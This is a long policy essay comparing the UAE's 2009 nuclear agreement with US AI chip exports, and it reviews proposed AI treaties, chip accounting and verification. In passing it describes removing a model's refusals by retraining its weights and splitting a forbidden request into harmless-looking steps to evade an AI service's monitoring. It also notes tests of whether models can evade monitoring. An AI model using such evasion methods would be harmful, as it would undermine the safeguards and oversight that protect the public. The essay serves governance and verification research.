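The American plans of 2024 are still proposals, but the United Arab Emirates (UAE) has already made deals for both nuclear power and AI chips. In 2009 it promised the United States not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and it then bought four power reactors from South Korea. Since 2025 the United States has been approving exports of advanced AI chips to the UAE. The nuclear agreement separates the benefit from the dangerous capability about as well as any agreement has, but the chip deal includes little to separate them.

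### Electricity without the means to make fuel

In 2008 the UAE expected its electricity demand to grow by 9 per cent a year. It could not get enough gas, and it thought solar and wind could meet only 6 or 7 per cent of peak demand by 2020. It decided to buy light-water reactors and import the fuel, as the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program and Proposed U.S. Nuclear Cooperation* recounts. The agreement with Washington made this policy a legal obligation by providing that the UAE "shall not possess sensitive nuclear facilities within its territory", which rules out enrichment and reprocessing plants.

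The UAE also had to bring the IAEA's Additional Protocol into force before the United States would license any exports. The protocol gives inspectors access to more places, including workshops and laboratories that hold no nuclear material. American officials and members of Congress call the package the "gold standard".

Separating reactors from enrichment works because a power reactor uses fuel without giving its owner the means to make more. An enrichment plant able to fuel all four reactors would do roughly 600,000 units of separative work a year. Enriching enough uranium for one bomb takes about 5,400 units, so the same plant could make enough for more than a hundred bombs a year. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said in 2007 that "one nuclear reactor by itself means nothing" and that industrial enrichment plants worried him more.

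The reactors make plutonium, probably more than a tonne a year together, so the ban on reprocessing matters as much as the ban on enrichment. The UAE is allowed to send its spent fuel to France or Britain for storage or reprocessing, but any plutonium extracted there cannot return to the UAE without American consent.

Canada had secured nothing like this from India in 1956. If the UAE breaks the ban, the United States can end cooperation and demand the return of what it supplied, along with any plutonium made with it. The ban continues after the agreement ends for as long as any of those supplies remain in the country. A reactor would be hard to ship back, so a halt to fuel deliveries is the more realistic threat. It would work slowly, because a reactor of this kind needs new fuel about every 18 months, which leaves the UAE time to negotiate or find another supplier.

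The UAE received the electricity that Eisenhower had promised and that North Korea never got. The four reactors at Barakah can generate 5.6 gigawatts, equal to more than a third of the country's total capacity in 2010. The fourth began commercial operation in 2024, about four years late, and the plant can meet roughly a quarter of the country's demand.

The UAE gave up rather little in return. In 2010 it had no nuclear material under safeguards, let alone an enrichment plant. The agreement is good evidence that a supplier can deliver the benefit without the capability, but weak evidence that the benefit can persuade a state to forgo a capability it badly wants.

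### Why Saudi Arabia held out for more

The UAE is the only country in the region to have accepted these terms, according to the law firm Steptoe's *The US-Saudi Nuclear Deal*. Saudi Arabia negotiated with Washington for more than a decade but would not renounce enrichment or accept the Additional Protocol. It insisted on keeping the enrichment rights it believes the NPT gives its members, as J Street's *What to Know About the US-Saudi Nuclear Agreement* explains. Iran relies on the same reading of the treaty.

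Saudi Arabia also had more to lose than the UAE, because renouncing enrichment would have meant giving up both a hoped-for industry and a shorter route to a weapon. Its energy minister said in 2023 that the kingdom wanted the "entire nuclear fuel cycle" and would export fuel. Its crown prince had said in 2018 that if Iran developed a bomb, "we will follow suit as soon as possible". The industry was a more doubtful prospect than the route to a weapon, because international experts have judged that some Saudi uranium would be "severely uneconomic" to mine.

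In July 2026 the United States agreed to much looser terms with Saudi Arabia. According to the Arms Control Association (2026), the agreement provides for a two-year joint study of enrichment. If both governments then agree, Saudi Arabia could host enrichment to 5 per cent, and after a further study to 20 per cent. Enriching uranium to 20 per cent takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. Saudi Arabia does not have to adopt the Additional Protocol. A separate safeguards agreement covers the sites where the two countries cooperate, but apparently gives inspectors no right to visit suspicious sites elsewhere. Washington offered these terms while pressing Iran to give up its enriched uranium, as de Guzman (2026) notes in *U.S. Reaches Landmark Nuclear Deal With Saudi Arabia*.

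Press reports describe a "black box", an enrichment plant that Americans would build and run on Saudi soil without letting Saudis near the centrifuges. The United States has never transferred enrichment technology to a state without nuclear weapons, even in this form. The arrangement might protect the know-how, but the centrifuges would still be inside Saudi Arabia. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that the Saudis could spy on the plant or seize it, and that this could force a future president to destroy it. A government that seized an enrichment plant could make bomb material, whereas the reactors at Barakah would soon run out of fuel if they were seized.

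Supporters of the deal argue that China or Russia would otherwise provide the technology with fewer safeguards. Steptoe quotes a Saudi commentator close to the court who warned that the kingdom "could partner with China instead". The Arms Control Association doubts this, since neither country has supplied enrichment technology to Saudi Arabia. Russia's state nuclear company also prefers to sell reactors with fuel for their whole lifetime, and a customer with its own enrichment plant would not need that fuel. This is a good reason to expect Russia to be reluctant, though its government might give up fuel sales to gain influence in Riyadh.

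AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) forecast on 3 December that the agreement would take effect later that month. President Trump has said that Saudi Arabia must first join the Abraham Accords and so recognise Israel, a condition not in the agreement. The Democrats, who won both houses of Congress in November, could also make the deal hard to carry out.

The concession may extend beyond Saudi Arabia. The UAE's agreement entitles it to terms no less favourable than those of any other Middle Eastern state without nuclear weapons. If a neighbour gets a better deal, the UAE can ask for talks on amending its own, which could now help to lower standards. A similar clause in Egypt's 1981 agreement had the opposite effect in 2009, when it obliged the United States to make the UAE's terms at least as strict as Egypt's. An AI supplier that gave one ally a model's weights could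 expect the others to ask for them too, even without such a clause.

### Chips with no limit on training

The UAE and the United States signed a framework for cooperation on AI in May 2025. Reuters reported that month that the UAE might import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. About 100,000 a year would go to G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, and the rest to American companies building data centres in the country. G42's first big approval came in November 2025, when the US Commerce Department let it buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

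That is still enough computing power to complete a training run at the regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 33 days, if each of the 35,000 chips does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second.

The department then dropped most of the licensing. Its July rule in the Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), lets certain buyers import any number of advanced chips without a licence. These buyers include UAE government agencies, among them the armed forces, and eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 are also on the list, but their approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless they become American companies by then or apply again. Other companies in the UAE still need a licence unless the department adds them to the list.

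G42 is building a one-gigawatt computing cluster called Stargate UAE, within a planned campus of five gigawatts. As of October 2026, the first 200 megawatts were due to start operating before the end of the year, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. Under the plan announced in 2025, OpenAI and Oracle will operate the cluster. At full size, the campus would use almost as much electricity as Barakah generates.

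The conditions on the chips concern who owns and uses them. The rule sets no maximum size for a training run and requires no safety tests or proof of what a model will do. General American restrictions on end uses still apply. Under guidance from May 2025, exporters may need a licence if they know the chips will be used to train a model for a Chinese customer's military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. But G42 or an American company could train an unverified general agent in Abu Dhabi without breaking the rule.

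| | Nuclear agreement, 2009 | Chip rule, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the UAE can import | Reactors, fuel and training | Advanced AI chips |
| What it gives up | Enrichment and reprocessing | No kind of AI |
| Who checks | IAEA inspectors with wide access | American export officials |
| What the supplier can take back | Future fuel and, on paper, everything it supplied | Permission to buy more chips |

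Washington wanted something other than restraint in AI. The rule cites the UAE's help against Iran, its investments of over $1 trillion in the United States and its controls on sensitive exports. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) adds revenue for American technology companies to these benefits. The Commerce Department's main security worry was that the chips might end up elsewhere. Requiring G42 to become American makes some sense as a way to keep the technology out of Chinese hands, but it does nothing to make the company's models safer. Critics also fear that Beijing could simply rent the computing power, as Mattone (2026) reports in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*.

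The UAE's imported AI chips are closer to an enrichment plant than to reactor fuel, because the same chips can train a harmless model one month and a dangerous one the next. American operators run the campus, so it resembles the Saudi black box and carries similar risks. If the UAE seized the site, the chips would keep working for years, and the UAE could get at any model weights stored there.

The UAE also depends on its suppliers, but only for growth. In November, Hancock (2026) reported in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* that trouble at Nvidia could complicate the region's plans.

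### Whether AI has a peaceful mode

Critics of the nuclear comparison would say that even a better-written chip rule could not have reproduced the 2009 agreement. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue that no "mode" separates peaceful AI from harmful AI. A system that helps chemists find new drugs could help a terrorist make a nerve agent, and one that writes a company's mass emails could just as easily write propaganda. Developers can train a model to refuse such requests, but anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals with a little more training.

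Klyman and Piliero contrast this with nuclear technology, where they see a firm line because, in their account, reprocessing and enrichment to bomb grade have no peaceful purpose. The line is less clear than they suggest, since reprocessing also has a civilian use and the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for reactors or bombs.

The 2009 agreement avoids this problem by dividing the work between countries. Foreign plants enrich the uranium, and the UAE receives finished fuel that has little use except to run a reactor. The critics are right that a promise about how the owner will use a general-purpose model cannot make it peaceful, but a supplier could keep the model and deliver something the model has made.

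Afina and Lewis (2023) point out in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* that nuclear materials leave distinctive traces, so a routine inspection can expose secret work from a tiny sample. Software leaves no such traces, so inspectors would struggle to find a forbidden model that a country ran alongside its verified systems.

AI Frontiers makes the economic version of the argument, that an export cartel works only if its members control something nobody else can provide. If free models are good enough for most business and military purposes, a country has little reason to accept a supplier's conditions in exchange for its AI. Both objections would still apply even if a supplier could offer a perfectly safe product, because they concern what the recipient can get or build elsewhere.

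### Weights, remote access and finished products

How far the benefit separates from the danger depends on what the supplier delivers. A finished product can be purely software or can control physical machinery, and the difference matters enough to list them separately:

| What the supplier delivers | Can the recipient put it to other uses? | What the supplier learns | What happens if the supplier stops |
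| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model weights | Yes, by retraining the model | Nothing | The model keeps working |
| Monitored remote access | Yes, if the monitoring misses it | Every request | Access ends within minutes |
| A proved software library | Very little | Nothing | The library keeps working |
| A verified grid controller | Very little | How the grid is laid out and where it is weak | The controller works until the grid outgrows its proof |

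The critics' argument applies in full to model weights. A recipient could retrain the model, and a safety proof for the original would not cover the retrained version. A supplier could instead lock encrypted weights inside secure hardware in the recipient's country. That would be another black box, and its safety would depend on whether the recipient's engineers could break into it.

With remote access, the model stays on the supplier's computers, so the recipient cannot retrain it and the supplier can refuse requests for help making a nerve agent. But the recipient is still using a general-purpose system, so the supplier has to separate peaceful from harmful uses one request at a time. A chemist could break a forbidden project into steps that each look like ordinary drug research. A state could also collect millions of answers and train its own model on them.

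Better monitoring would catch more of this, but it would also reveal more about the recipient. Inspectors at Barakah can account for every fuel assembly without knowing who uses the electricity, but a company that monitors an AI service could see patients' records, unpublished research and drafts of ministers' speeches. A government might reasonably find that more intrusive than an IAEA inspection.

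The dependence would also be more severe. If the supplier cut off access, hospitals and ministries would lose the service the same day, whereas the UAE would have months before its reactors ran short of fuel. The supplier could soften this by promising a long notice period or letting a third country host a second copy of the service. Either step would give up some of the leverage that made remote access attractive to the supplier.

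**Finished products.** A proved software library, such as code that reads files without letting an attacker take over the computer, is the easiest benefit to separate. The recipient can check the proof for itself, and nobody can turn a file reader into a general agent. The supplier doesn't need to monitor how the library is used. For the same reasons, providing it gives the supplier no continuing influence. In dangerous fields such as drug design, the product needs to be even narrower. The supplier could deliver the formula for one tested medicine and keep the system that found it.

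A grid controller is the closest equivalent to reactor fuel. It does one job, and it needs renewing because its safety proof holds only while the grid stays within the limits that engineers assumed. If they proved a controller safe for demand up to 20 per cent above today's level, and demand grew by 9 per cent a year, as the UAE expected in 2008, the grid would pass that limit in a little over two years. The recipient would then need a new model of the grid and a new proof, roughly as often as a reactor needs refuelling.

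An important difference is that a reactor stops without fuel, whereas an operator could leave an expired controller switched on. The supplier could prevent this by building in a time limit, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest for verified systems generally. Few governments would accept a time limit that let a foreign supplier black out their cities. They might accept one that handed control to a simpler backup controller, so that losing the supplier made electricity more expensive but didn't cut it off. A supplier could also threaten higher prices more credibly than a blackout, since they would do less harm to ordinary people.

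To build the controller, the supplier would need to know how the power stations and cables behave and which failures would bring down the grid. An enemy could use the same information in an attack. The recipient could keep some of it at home by having its own engineers write the world model with public tools, then sending abroad only what the supplier needed for the proof. But the proof concerns the details of the grid, so the recipient would struggle to hide them all. Nuclear fuel suppliers, by contrast, need to know about the reactor but much less about the country around it.

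The bigger drawback is the loss of generality. Barakah's electricity is safe to hand over and can run a hospital, a factory or a data centre. Most finished AI products do only one thing, so a country that accepted only those would need a great many of them. Much of AI's value to people is that they can ask it for something nobody planned in advance, which also makes a general agent hard to prove safe.

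The UAE is unlikely to accept finished AI products in place of chips today, because it would be giving up an industry it is already building. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, presents AI services as a future export business for the country, much as the Saudi energy minister talked of exporting nuclear fuel. The UAE had never planned to build an enrichment industry when it gave up enrichment in 2009, so the supplier would have to offer far more now than it did then.

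## Counting uranium and counting chips: the 2025 draft treaty to halt superintelligence

A supplier that offers benefits in return for restraint needs a way to check that the recipient isn't building what it agreed not to build elsewhere. Nuclear inspectors do this by keeping accounts of uranium and plutonium. AI models can't be weighed like nuclear material, so most plans for an AI treaty would keep accounts of the chips used to train them.

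In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe, published a full draft of a treaty to halt its development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) models much of the treaty on nuclear agreements.

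### How inspectors account for plutonium

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that inspectors start from a state's own declaration of how much nuclear material it has and where. They then take measurements, check the layout of each plant and keep it under surveillance between visits. Scher and colleagues quote IAEA figures of more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. The seals show inspectors whether a container has been opened since their last visit, but don't prevent anyone from opening it.

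For each plant, inspectors add the material that arrived to the opening stock and subtract what left. They compare the result with the measured closing stock and call the difference "material unaccounted for". It is rarely zero, because plutonium sticks to pipes and every instrument has some error.

If a reprocessing plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it with an error of 1 per cent, the year's total is uncertain by 80 kg. That is ten times the IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium, which is 8 kg. If 80 kg is the standard deviation and inspectors want no more than one false alarm in 20 years, they cannot treat a gap in the accounts as suspicious until it reaches about 130 kg. They would have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a diversion only if it reached about 260 kg, or 33 significant quantities.

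More frequent stocktaking helps, because the same plant separates about 670 kg a month, and 1 per cent of that is less than 7 kg. It helps much less if the error always runs in the same direction. A scale that consistently reads 1 per cent low will miss 80 kg a year however often anyone uses it. This problem arose at Japan's Tokai reprocessing plant, where Japanese officials disclosed in 2003 that measured output over 25 years was 206 kg less than expected. A later analysis reduced the unexplained part to 59 kg, still seven significant quantities, and nobody found evidence of theft.

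Material accounting also needs a deadline, because inspectors have to detect a loss before the material can be made into a bomb. The IAEA's traditional goal is to detect the loss of a significant quantity of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month. It allows three months for plutonium in spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium, because a state would need longer to turn these materials into a weapon.

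### What Iraq left out

All of this concerns material that a state has declared. Iraq belonged to the NPT, and IAEA inspectors checked its declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year and found nothing missing. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered a large secret enrichment programme. Its engineers had been separating uranium isotopes with giant electromagnets, a method from the Manhattan Project that most specialists thought obsolete. Some of the secret work took place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors had not visited.

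Iraq had also planned to divert material it had declared. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash programme to build a bomb with highly enriched uranium extracted from its safeguarded research reactor fuel. The Gulf War interrupted the work. IAEA inspections were about six months apart, so even accurate accounts of the material might have revealed the diversion too late.

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, which is meant to help inspectors find nuclear activities that a state has not declared. A state that accepts it must also declare its uranium mines, fuel-cycle research and workshops for making centrifuge parts. Inspectors can ask to visit such places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site, and wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material. The protocol is voluntary and does not let inspectors search a whole country, so they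 still rely on satellite images, trade records and intelligence to decide where to look.

An AI treaty would face both of the problems that Iraq exposed: hidden facilities, and the sudden misuse of declared ones.

### What the draft treaty forbids

The draft defines artificial superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could test for that safely, so the practical limits are on the number of arithmetic operations used in training:

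| Training run | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Advance report, approved methods only, and written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden, apart from exceptions for uses judged safe |
| More than 10²³ operations of further training on an existing model | Forbidden |

Anyone who breaks these limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors therefore do not have to establish a motive, which avoids the kind of argument India had with its suppliers over what "peaceful" meant.

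The upper limit was below the scale of some existing models, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which had taken about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues say nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, so they would rather set the limit too low than too high. They would prefer to restrict capabilities directly but, like Belfield, see no reliable way to predict them before training.

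Members would have to start accounting for their chips within 120 days. They would have to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and keep it in a facility open to inspection. They would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would stay on the register until someone certified its destruction. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory onwards.

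Sixteen H100s could reach 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. The chip limit and the training limit therefore support each other. A university laboratory could run small experiments without asking permission, while a forbidden training run on undeclared chips would take too long to be practical.

That is true only while training methods stay as they are. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after two years the 16 chips could train a model as capable as the forbidden one in less than three months. A single invention can also reduce the computation suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it about sevenfold, roughly as much as two years of ordinary progress.

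The draft therefore also restricts research. Members could not develop much better methods of training general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across many small sites, or more efficient AI chips. They also could not publish or teach prohibited research. Scher and colleagues believe that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this work. They would have governments check on these people through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Inspectors would look for unfamiliar methods in the medium-sized training runs, which could indicate illegal research.

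The limits on AI research are the hardest part of the draft to enforce. Inspectors can track chips by their serial numbers and electricity use, but a researcher can work out a better algorithm on paper. The limits are also the draft's clearest break with the peaceful-use bargain, because the NPT encourages members to share civilian science, while the draft would restrict a large part of it.

### What members would keep

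People could keep using the AI models that existed when the treaty took effect. The draft also encourages narrow applications such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and self-driving cars, some of which could get permission to train above the limit. Only members could own large clusters of AI chips or the machines that make the chips, which would give countries a reason to join. Non-members could still rent computing power in monitored data centres, though Scher and colleagues suggest that members could withdraw this access too. A non-member that pursued superintelligence could face sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattack or military attack.

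The draft also restricts its sponsors. American and Chinese companies would have to obey the same training limits as everyone else, and Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its lead. But the two countries would start as the only members of the governing council, each with a veto, so they would keep a special right to decide what counts as dangerous AI. A member must give 12 months' notice to withdraw, compared with three months under the NPT. MIRI's *Summary* explains that the other members could use that time to make sure the departing member did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

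Unlike Dalrymple's proposal, the draft requires no proof that an AI is safe. It would let existing general-purpose models keep running because Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that these models did not obviously seem able to do much to advance the creation of superintelligence. They warned that this judgment would become less certain the longer governments waited. If a model can do AI research by itself, inspectors have to monitor how people use it as well as whether anyone is training a new one, which is much harder.

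The two proposals could still fit together. A verified controller for a power grid would probably count as a narrow application. Dalrymple's gatekeeper is a harder case because it relies on powerful general models to write equations and find proofs, and the draft treaty would stop developers from making those models much better. The treaty's technical body would have to decide whether research to improve proof-finding was a safe application or a step towards superintelligence.

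### Chips as a substitute for plutonium

Scher and colleagues chose chips because few companies can make them. About 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips come from the Taiwanese company TSMC, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Nvidia designs most of them, only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them, and two or three companies make most of the specialised memory. China has begun to build its own supply chain, so this concentration may not last.

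Ordinary computers are a poor substitute for AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* points out that someone who combined hundreds of small chips to match one H100 would lose much of the chips' computing power to delays and memory limits.

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in one respect. Inspectors have to measure plutonium in a reprocessing plant because it is dissolved in liquid, but they can count chips and read their serial numbers, as they do with sealed fuel assemblies. A complete register of chips would have no equivalent of the 80 kg measurement error.

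Large clusters are also hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 H100s would be easy to find from its size and electricity use, and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult.

The main weakness of chips as a substitute for uranium is that, like centrifuges, they can be switched from permitted to forbidden work, a problem that also appeared in the UAE deal. Inspectors therefore have to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are.

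Chips also hold no record of how they were used, whereas the IAEA used chemical evidence in North Korea's plutonium to work out when the country had separated it. A cluster that trained a forbidden model last month looks the same as one that didn't. Even if inspectors later seize the cluster, its owner may still have a copy of the model.

Chips that owners acquired before any treaty existed are another problem. If a country had a million H100s and its register omitted 1 per cent of them, the missing 10,000 chips could complete a training run at the regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about nine and a half months. (This assumes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip.) Some of the plans Scher and colleagues reviewed would track only new chips, on the theory that these would soon outnumber the old ones. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored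 chips, not their share of the total.

Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. That median would be enough for almost five 100-day training runs at 10²⁶ operations if one buyer had all the chips, though the buyers were probably scattered. The United States had been restricting these exports since 2022, yet outsiders still could not estimate the number of smuggled chips to within a factor of ten.

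A treaty would make chip smuggling harder, because China would be helping to count the chips instead of trying to obtain them. But the incentive to smuggle would remain, since chips become more valuable on the black market as the legal limits tighten. Chips are also small and give off no radiation that would reveal them.

### Fewer chips every year

Assuming the same chip speed, a run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 29,000 chips for 100 days. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a cluster that large. But better methods reduce the number of chips needed to reach the same capability.

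*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the best recent estimate of how quickly this happens. The researchers combined results from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They also examined three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family differ in size but share the same training method. On average, doubling the computation added about 0.12 points on the scale. The leading models had been gaining about 0.3 points a year more than their extra computation could explain. Better methods therefore added as much capability each year as about two and a half doublings of computation, so the computation needed for a given capability fell roughly sixfold a year.

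The estimate is rough because it depends on just three model families, which gave results ranging from no improvement at all to fiftyfold a year. The table applies several rates to the run that now needs 29,000 chips:

| Efficiency gain per year | Chips needed after two years | Time until 16 chips are enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 29,000 | Never |
| Threefold | 3,200 | 6.8 years |
| Sixfold | 800 | 4.2 years |
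| Fiftyfold | 12 | 1.9 years |

At the central rate, the cluster shrinks in two years from a size that intelligence agencies can probably find to one that Scher and colleagues are not sure anyone can find. A little over two years later, the job would fit on hardware that their draft does not require owners to declare. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that chips' operations per dollar also rise about 1.3-fold a year, so the hidden cluster would become cheaper as well as smaller.

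Efficiency gains also give inspectors less time. If a state kept all 29,000 chips and seized them from inspectors, it would need 100 days today but less than three days after two years of sixfold annual gains. A register updated every 90 days would then be too infrequent to serve as a warning. The draft provides for continuous monitoring at declared sites, but other governments would still have very little time to react to an alarm.

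Progress may not continue at this rate, especially if a treaty restricts the research behind it. A hidden laboratory would also need chips for experiments as well as for the training run, unless others had already published the methods. And the figures assume a fixed level of capability, so a cheat would need more chips than the table shows if the dangerous level lies well above today's. But the nuclear regime has never had to deal with a comparable fall in the material a weapon requires. Engineers have built better centrifuges, yet a bomb still needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as it did in 1945.

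### What Anthropic disclosed about its training

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026 by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gives new evidence that training computation can be a misleading measure of a model's capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so a treaty with that limit would have allowed them. Kaplan attributes the low operation counts to rapid progress in algorithms, though he still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

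The draft's limit is a hundred times lower, but it would also need regular revision. If methods improved sixfold in the year after its publication, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations could now match one that took 6 × 10²⁴ in 2025. The larger number is slightly more than the training compute Scher and colleagues list for DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two models near the frontier at the time. They expected such improvements and gave the treaty's technical body the power to lower the limits. In an emergency, its director could lower them immediately, but the change would last only if both the United States and China agreed to it within 30 days.

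Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested a different measure the month before. Companies would set limits based partly on pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. They would cross each limit only when they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Loss has the advantage of reflecting better algorithms as well as more chips. But Kaplan points out that it does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of capability. A limit on loss alone could also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety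 risks.

Anthropic proposes testing the finished models instead, to see what they can do, whether they can evade monitoring and how much they contribute to building their successors. Outside evaluators would have access to the company's internal work. This measures the danger more directly than counting chips does, but an American laboratory would be much more reluctant to give Chinese inspectors that access than to let them read the chips' serial numbers. Testing also works only for models the inspectors know about.

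### Plan A: publish the research and watch the chips

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in 2026, proposes a rival plan that takes the opposite approach to research. It would make all AI research public, so that companies in many countries could catch up and no one could make a dangerous discovery in secret. Six American forecasters and researchers wrote the plan, which they call Plan A, as a recommendation, not a forecast. In their scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040.

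*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) describes a plan in which the two countries would track 98.5 per cent of chips at audited sites. The technology for monitoring those sites without trusting their owners would take one or two years to develop, and the plan assumes about ten years before untrackable computing power becomes a serious problem. Each country would install devices in the other's data centres to enforce pauses in training. Each would also put its newest computers where the other could reach them, so a country that broke the deal could expect to lose the chips it needed to benefit from breaking it.

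| | MIRI's draft treaty | Plan A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier AI | Stops, possibly for decades | Advances slowly, with a pause in the mid-2030s |
| General AI research | Restricted | Published |
| Main way to cheat | Secret research | Secret chips |

Publishing the research solves the draft treaty's hardest enforcement problem, since nobody has to investigate what scientists are thinking about. It is also closer to the NPT's promise to share knowledge. But it gives the best available methods to anyone with hidden chips. If the world had 20 million H100s, for example, 300,000 would be untracked even if the 98.5 per cent target were met. Few governments could gather them all in one place without attracting attention, but about a tenth of them would be enough for a 100-day run of 10²⁶ operations.

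Kaplan's disclosure therefore matters more for Plan A than for the draft treaty. The day after it appeared, the LessWrong user backslashN argued in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that unmonitored clusters might become dangerous much sooner than the plan assumes. Another commenter concluded that the pause could not last as long. Vladimir Nesov replied to backslashN that Kaplan was describing most of Anthropic's models and that the strongest had probably used more. Nesov guessed that a model at the level of Claude Fable 5.0 might have taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations and might still need about 10²⁶ with the latest methods.

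If Nesov is right, a secret project would still need a cluster that intelligence agencies could probably find, which is reassuring for the next year or two. But at sixfold gains a year, the table shows that in 4.2 years 16 chips could do what 29,000 do now. That is less than half of Plan A's ten-year window. Publishing every advance would make those gains harder to slow.

Dean and Larsen (2026), who helped write Plan A, later proposed in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that each company record every job its declared chips perform, so that auditors can see how much computing power goes into making AI more capable. In their example, a company that slowed down would cut this share from 66 to 20 per cent and use more of its chips to serve customers. They concede that basic records would be too easy to falsify, but argue that extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6 per cent even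 if companies tried to cheat.

This is the closest AI has come to material accountancy, and the size of the error matters as it does for nuclear material. If auditors missed 6 per cent of the work done on a million chips, the missed work would equal the output of 60,000 chips, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about seven weeks. An error of that size may be tolerable if the aim is to slow a whole industry, but it is far too large for a ban on a single dangerous training run.

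### What inspectors could check today

A long Oxford study from July 2025 asked which AI agreements states could actually verify. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, deliberately made the task difficult. They assumed that developers would learn to spread training across many small data centres, that algorithms would improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work that a treaty might also have to cover. Their conclusions for different kinds of agreement were:

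| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious work? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sharing chips or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Pooling resources in an international project | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulating what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

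Trading benefits for restraint is awkward because states can already check that a supplier has delivered its chips, but cannot yet check that the recipient is keeping its promise about what to train. A supplier that delivered chips now would repeat the mistake Canada made with the CIRUS reactor, when it relied on a promise it could not check.

The missing technology has to show what a data centre is computing without exposing the data. Harack and colleagues suggest installing simple, single-purpose devices in data centres to record their activity. The two sides would also build a shared data centre that both had checked, where software could examine the records and report only whether the owner had followed the rules. Harack and colleagues expect this to work without any speculative advance, but somebody still has to build the devices and persuade armies to accept them.

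Some of the verification work has begun. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the engineering firm Amodo describes its pilot, which records network traffic on a rack of Nvidia chips and repeats some of the computations to see whether the results match. Another company, Lucid Computing, is testing similar methods against a government-funded team that tries to defeat them. These tests use racks of chips, and a large data centre may contain thousands of racks.

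In the meantime, inspectors could use cruder methods. Scher and colleagues suggest that they could require slow cables between chips, because training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than answering users' questions does. This might not work for long. In reinforcement learning, chips spend much of their time running the model on practice problems, which looks a lot like ordinary use, and Harack and colleagues assume that training over slower connections will become practical anyway.

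The draft treaty requires owners to switch off their chips when inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing. Inspectors can easily verify that chips are off, so a treaty could begin before the technology for monitoring their use is ready. But members would lose much of the AI they had joined to keep, at least until inspectors had that technology.

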